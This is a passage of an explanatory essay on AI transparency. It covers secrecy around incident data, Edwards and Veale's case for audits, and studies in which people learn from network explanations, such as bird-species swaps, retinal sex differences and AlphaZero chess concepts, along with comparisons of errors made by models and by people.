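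This lets the forum see secrets without making them public, but everyone else must rely on the forum's diligence. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, reports that the notice opening the November query marks the total number of incidents as confidential. If so, the public knows that most incidents came after the repair, but not whether that means six out of ten or sixty out of a hundred.

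There are better reasons to keep some records secret than others. A network's weights are valuable to competitors but nearly useless to a parent or a defendant. Video may show children's faces, and a burglar could exploit details about what lighting defeats a face search. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing how many stopped buses a fleet has encountered and how many it has passed, but publishing those two numbers would settle much of the dispute in Austin. A police force's counts of face searches, arrests and mistaken arrests are not trade secrets.

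Even full disclosure doesn't make an account true. Waymo described its own defect in the recall report, and deployers will describe their own decisions in Article 86 explanations. Such accounts can mislead even if every statement in them is true, because their writers can choose which causes to emphasise and report the measures that favour them. For example, a police force can stress that an officer confirmed the match, and a company can count citations where someone else would count incidents.

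The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm mostly want something done about the harm, and that outside audits may serve them better than individual explanations. The cases above largely support their argument. Lipps's bank records, not an explanation of the match, placed her in another state, and the Austin district's bus cameras exposed incidents that Waymo's account of the defect did not fully explain. But before an audit or a lawsuit can begin, someone has to know there is a decision to contest. A short, accurate notice that a face search led to the arrest would have let several of these people contest it much earlier.

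## Transparency for teaching people

A perception system that outperforms people may rely on features that nobody has noticed, and an explanation could teach people to look for them. Selvaraju and colleagues call this machine teaching. It is the third purpose of explanations in their Grad-CAM paper, and they reserve it for tasks where AI is much stronger than people.

Unlike explanations for other purposes, an explanation meant to teach people has to use features they can learn to perceive, so an exact account in terms of pixel values would be useless. It also has to help them do better afterwards without the machine. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, first alone, then with a network's answer and confidence, and then with up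 to 12 boxes marking the evidence as well. This design measures how much the boxes help while they are on the screen, but finding out whether the ophthalmologists learned anything would require testing them again without the network.

A fair test also needs a comparison group that practises without the explanation, because practice alone can teach people a lot. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* cites an experiment by Hegdé in which people with no medical training learned to recognize visibly abnormal mammograms at a rate above chance. They needed about 600 practice cases.

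### Bird species

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, taught people to tell similar birds apart by showing them which part of one bird would have to look like the other. To compare a crested auklet with a red-faced cormorant, for example, the method works like this:

1. Run a photograph of each bird through the network and divide its last feature maps into a grid of 7 by 7 cells.
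2. Replace one cell of the auklet's grid with one cell of the cormorant's, and compute the new score for "cormorant".
3. Try all 49 × 49 = 2,401 such swaps and keep the one that raises the score most.
4. Highlight the two matching regions in the photographs. In this example, they are the beaks.

An ordinary heatmap might also have highlighted the auklet's crown and slender neck, even though the cormorant's are similar. The swap leaves out features the two birds share, as a contrastive explanation should.

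The learners were 26 graduate students of machine learning. In each session they practised on nine photographs of two species and then classified five more from memory. When they made a mistake while practising, they saw the highlighted regions, a Grad-CAM heatmap, or only a message that they were wrong. Their average test scores were 78.8% with the highlighted regions, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with the message alone, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

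The gain over the message alone was less than half a photograph in five. Researchers usually require a confidence level of 95% to call a gain statistically significant, but this one reached only 87%, and the gain over Grad-CAM only 51%. *SCOUT* (2020), which reports a similar experiment, describes the highlighted regions as "much more effective" than right-or-wrong feedback, which is too strong. In a smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, scores rose from 61.7% without explanations to 72.4% with them.

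The swaps can also be nonsensical. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, the method replaces a bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) changed the method to favour swaps between matching body parts, and tested it with 25 online workers on 155 pairs of species. After studying ten pairs of photographs with everything but the highlighted regions blurred, the workers scored 80.5%, compared with 76.7% with the older method.

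The gap was much wider, at 82.1% to 64.3%, on photographs the researchers chose because the new method matched body parts better. This choice deliberately exaggerates the advantage, but the result still suggests that people learn poorly from mismatched highlights. The study had no group that learned from ordinary photographs, so its results can be used to rank the explanations but not to tell whether any of them is better than no explanation.

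Bird species are convenient for testing whether a network's explanations can work as lessons, because most people don't know the species. But experts do, and field guides already list the differences, so these experiments don't show whether a network can teach something that nobody knew.

### The sex of a retina

Ophthalmologists can't tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that predicts sex from these photographs with an AUROC of 0.97. Its heatmaps often highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists could see from the heatmaps where to look, but not which features distinguished the sexes. Ilanchezian (2021) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence of how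 these regions differed between men and women.

In 2023 Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated such pictures as a source of hypotheses:

1. They trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex.
2. They studied heatmaps, and photographs that a program had altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes. From these pictures they derived 14 hypotheses.
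3. They measured the 14 features in 100 new photographs. Nine differed significantly between men and women.
4. They measured those nine again in another 400 photographs, and five held up.

The table shows six of the nine. The numbers are differences between the averages for men and women, in standard deviations.

| Feature | In 100 photographs | In 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
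| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points and endpoints in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More of the whole retina covered by vessels in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every difference was smaller in the larger sample, and some almost disappeared. Without the last step, ophthalmologists would have learned to look for differences that may not exist.

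The heatmaps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests with randomized weights. This failure matters less here than it would in debugging, because the researchers used measurements of real eyes to decide which hypotheses to keep. The measurements don't prove that the network used any of the five features, but a learner only needs features that distinguish the two groups. An explanation can therefore help people learn even if it misrepresents how the network works.

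Researchers may not need the explanation. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that combined known clinical measurements, such as vessel angles and optic disc shape, and reached an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues say the success of the networks inspired that work, so knowing that the task was possible may have been as useful as any heatmap.

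The five differences are also hard to see. Men's eyes averaged 349 branching points and endpoints and women's averaged 333, but the standard deviation within each sex was more than 50. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone who was shown one man's eye and one woman's, counted perfectly, and always chose the eye with the higher count would pick the man's about 58% of the time. Highlighting a region, as in the bird experiments, would not help much with a difference like this.

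Delavari and colleagues nevertheless taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The training took about 15 minutes and included a short illustrated presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after the training, participants tried to pick the man's eye in each of 100 pairs, without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the others' from 52.0% to 66.2%.

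No group practised without the presentation, so the study can't separate the effect of the five features from that of the feedback. Fifty pairs is far fewer than Hegdé's 600 mammograms, so it's plausible that the presentation helped, but the two tasks may not be equally hard. The study also didn't test whether the skill lasted.

The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of chick sexing by Biederman and Shiffrar, in which novices did about as well as professionals once they knew which simple feature to look for. Finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it, and a network could help most by finding features.

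The AUROC measures how often a network would pick the man's eye from a pair, so people's scores are roughly comparable with a network's. Delavari and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. They suggest that people may have learned everything they could from the network. But Poplin and colleagues' network, trained on about 1.8 million images, reached 0.97, and nobody has yet turned most of that advantage into features that people can use.

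Recognizing a patient's sex from a retinal image has little clinical use, since sex is normally in the patient's record. Delavari and colleagues chose this task because the labels were easy to get, and they hope to find signs of conditions such as Alzheimer's disease in the same way. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) describes networks trained to recognize sex in eyes with diabetic damage, to find out whether the disease looks different in men and women. In this case the people learning from the networks are researchers, who hope to learn about the disease.

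### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess offers a useful comparison because the learner has no trouble seeing the evidence. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A journal published the work in 2025. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker ones, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it passed two filters:

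- It was teachable, meaning that example positions helped another network choose the right moves in similar positions.
- It was novel, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four improved. Four players are too few to rule out chance or the effect of practice, but the result suggests that experts can learn an idea from examples even when nobody has put it into words.

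A grandmaster and AlphaZero work from the same board and pieces, but a network looking at a photograph may use differences in brightness that are too faint for the human eye. A second network could probably learn those differences too, so they would pass the teachability filter, which is why the test learner for perception has to be a person.

### Ahead on average, behind on easy cases

The Grad-CAM scheme matches debugging, trust and teaching to different levels of machine ability, which assumes that a system is about equally strong on all the cases it handles. Suppose a network and a doctor both judge the same 100 scans:

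| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 78 | 12 |
| Network wrong | 7 | 3 |

The network got 90 scans right and the doctor got 85, and the doctor could learn from the 12 that only the network got right. But the developer still has to investigate the network's ten errors, and the doctor needs to know when to overrule the network, as with the seven scans that only the doctor got right. So all three purposes of transparency apply at once, each to a different set of scans.

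Overall accuracy doesn't tell us how far the errors overlap. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of images that the network and the person both get right or both get wrong, and expected agreement is the share their accuracies would produce by chance. If each is right on 90 of 100 images, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Error consistency is then 1 if they miss the same ten images, and (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11 if they miss ten different ones.

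Xu and colleagues used this measure in March 2026 to compare people with models on photographs distorted by blur, noise, low contrast and other changes. They ranked the distortions by how much each one lowered people's accuracy. The models were usually more accurate than people on clear or slightly altered photographs, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. A hospital or carmaker could therefore have a network that is more accurate than people when the lens is clean but less accurate when it is dirty.

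People also agreed with each other about which images were hard more than they agreed with almost any of the models. Vision transformers had the least human-like errors on moderately distorted images, although they were often very accurate. These were older models, such as VGG, ResNet and CLIP, so the results may not hold for the newest systems.

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), Guo and colleagues tested newer models. Even the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 53.6%, almost 40 points below people. Its score fell to 6.6% without the images, so it was using them but still getting many of them wrong. More than half of all the models' failures were misreadings of something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person is facing, even though the researchers had rejected questions that only required recognizing a detail.

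The ranking of models also depended on the type of question. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6% overall, nine points below GPT-6 Astra. But on questions about whether someone could reach something, Claude Opus 5.5 got 59% right and GPT-6 Astra got 22%.

Letting models work through a problem in many steps with software tools reduced some errors. On a subset of 388 questions, it raised Claude Opus 5's score from 31% to 51%. But zooming in on a flat image doesn't restore its depth, and across four such setups, the number of failures in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101.

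The design of the test favours people. Reviewers kept only 522 of 3,466 proposed questions, and they all had to agree on each answer, so questions that divide people were excluded. The test shows that the strongest models fail on many questions that people find easy, but because of this selection, the gap between people and models does not measure vision in general.

The same is true of systems that are clearly superhuman at their task. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a network that predicted sex correctly for 86.5% of the eyes in its original test data. On data from elsewhere, its accuracy was 78.6% overall and 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task without training, so they could learn from the network. But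 it also needs debugging, and users should trust it less when the fovea is diseased.

Even Go, one of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples of the third stage, doesn't fit that stage exactly. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional, by slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones. Another program had discovered the weakness. Pelrine learned the tactic by studying that program's games, and KataGo's developers learned of a bug to fix.

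A system that succeeds only where people already do has little to teach them, so that part of the scheme still holds. But the system has to be compared with people separately for each kind of image, and a single overall score can't show which purpose should come first. For the retinal network, that could mean using images of healthy eyes to teach ophthalmologists and images of eyes with a diseased fovea to look for faults in the network.
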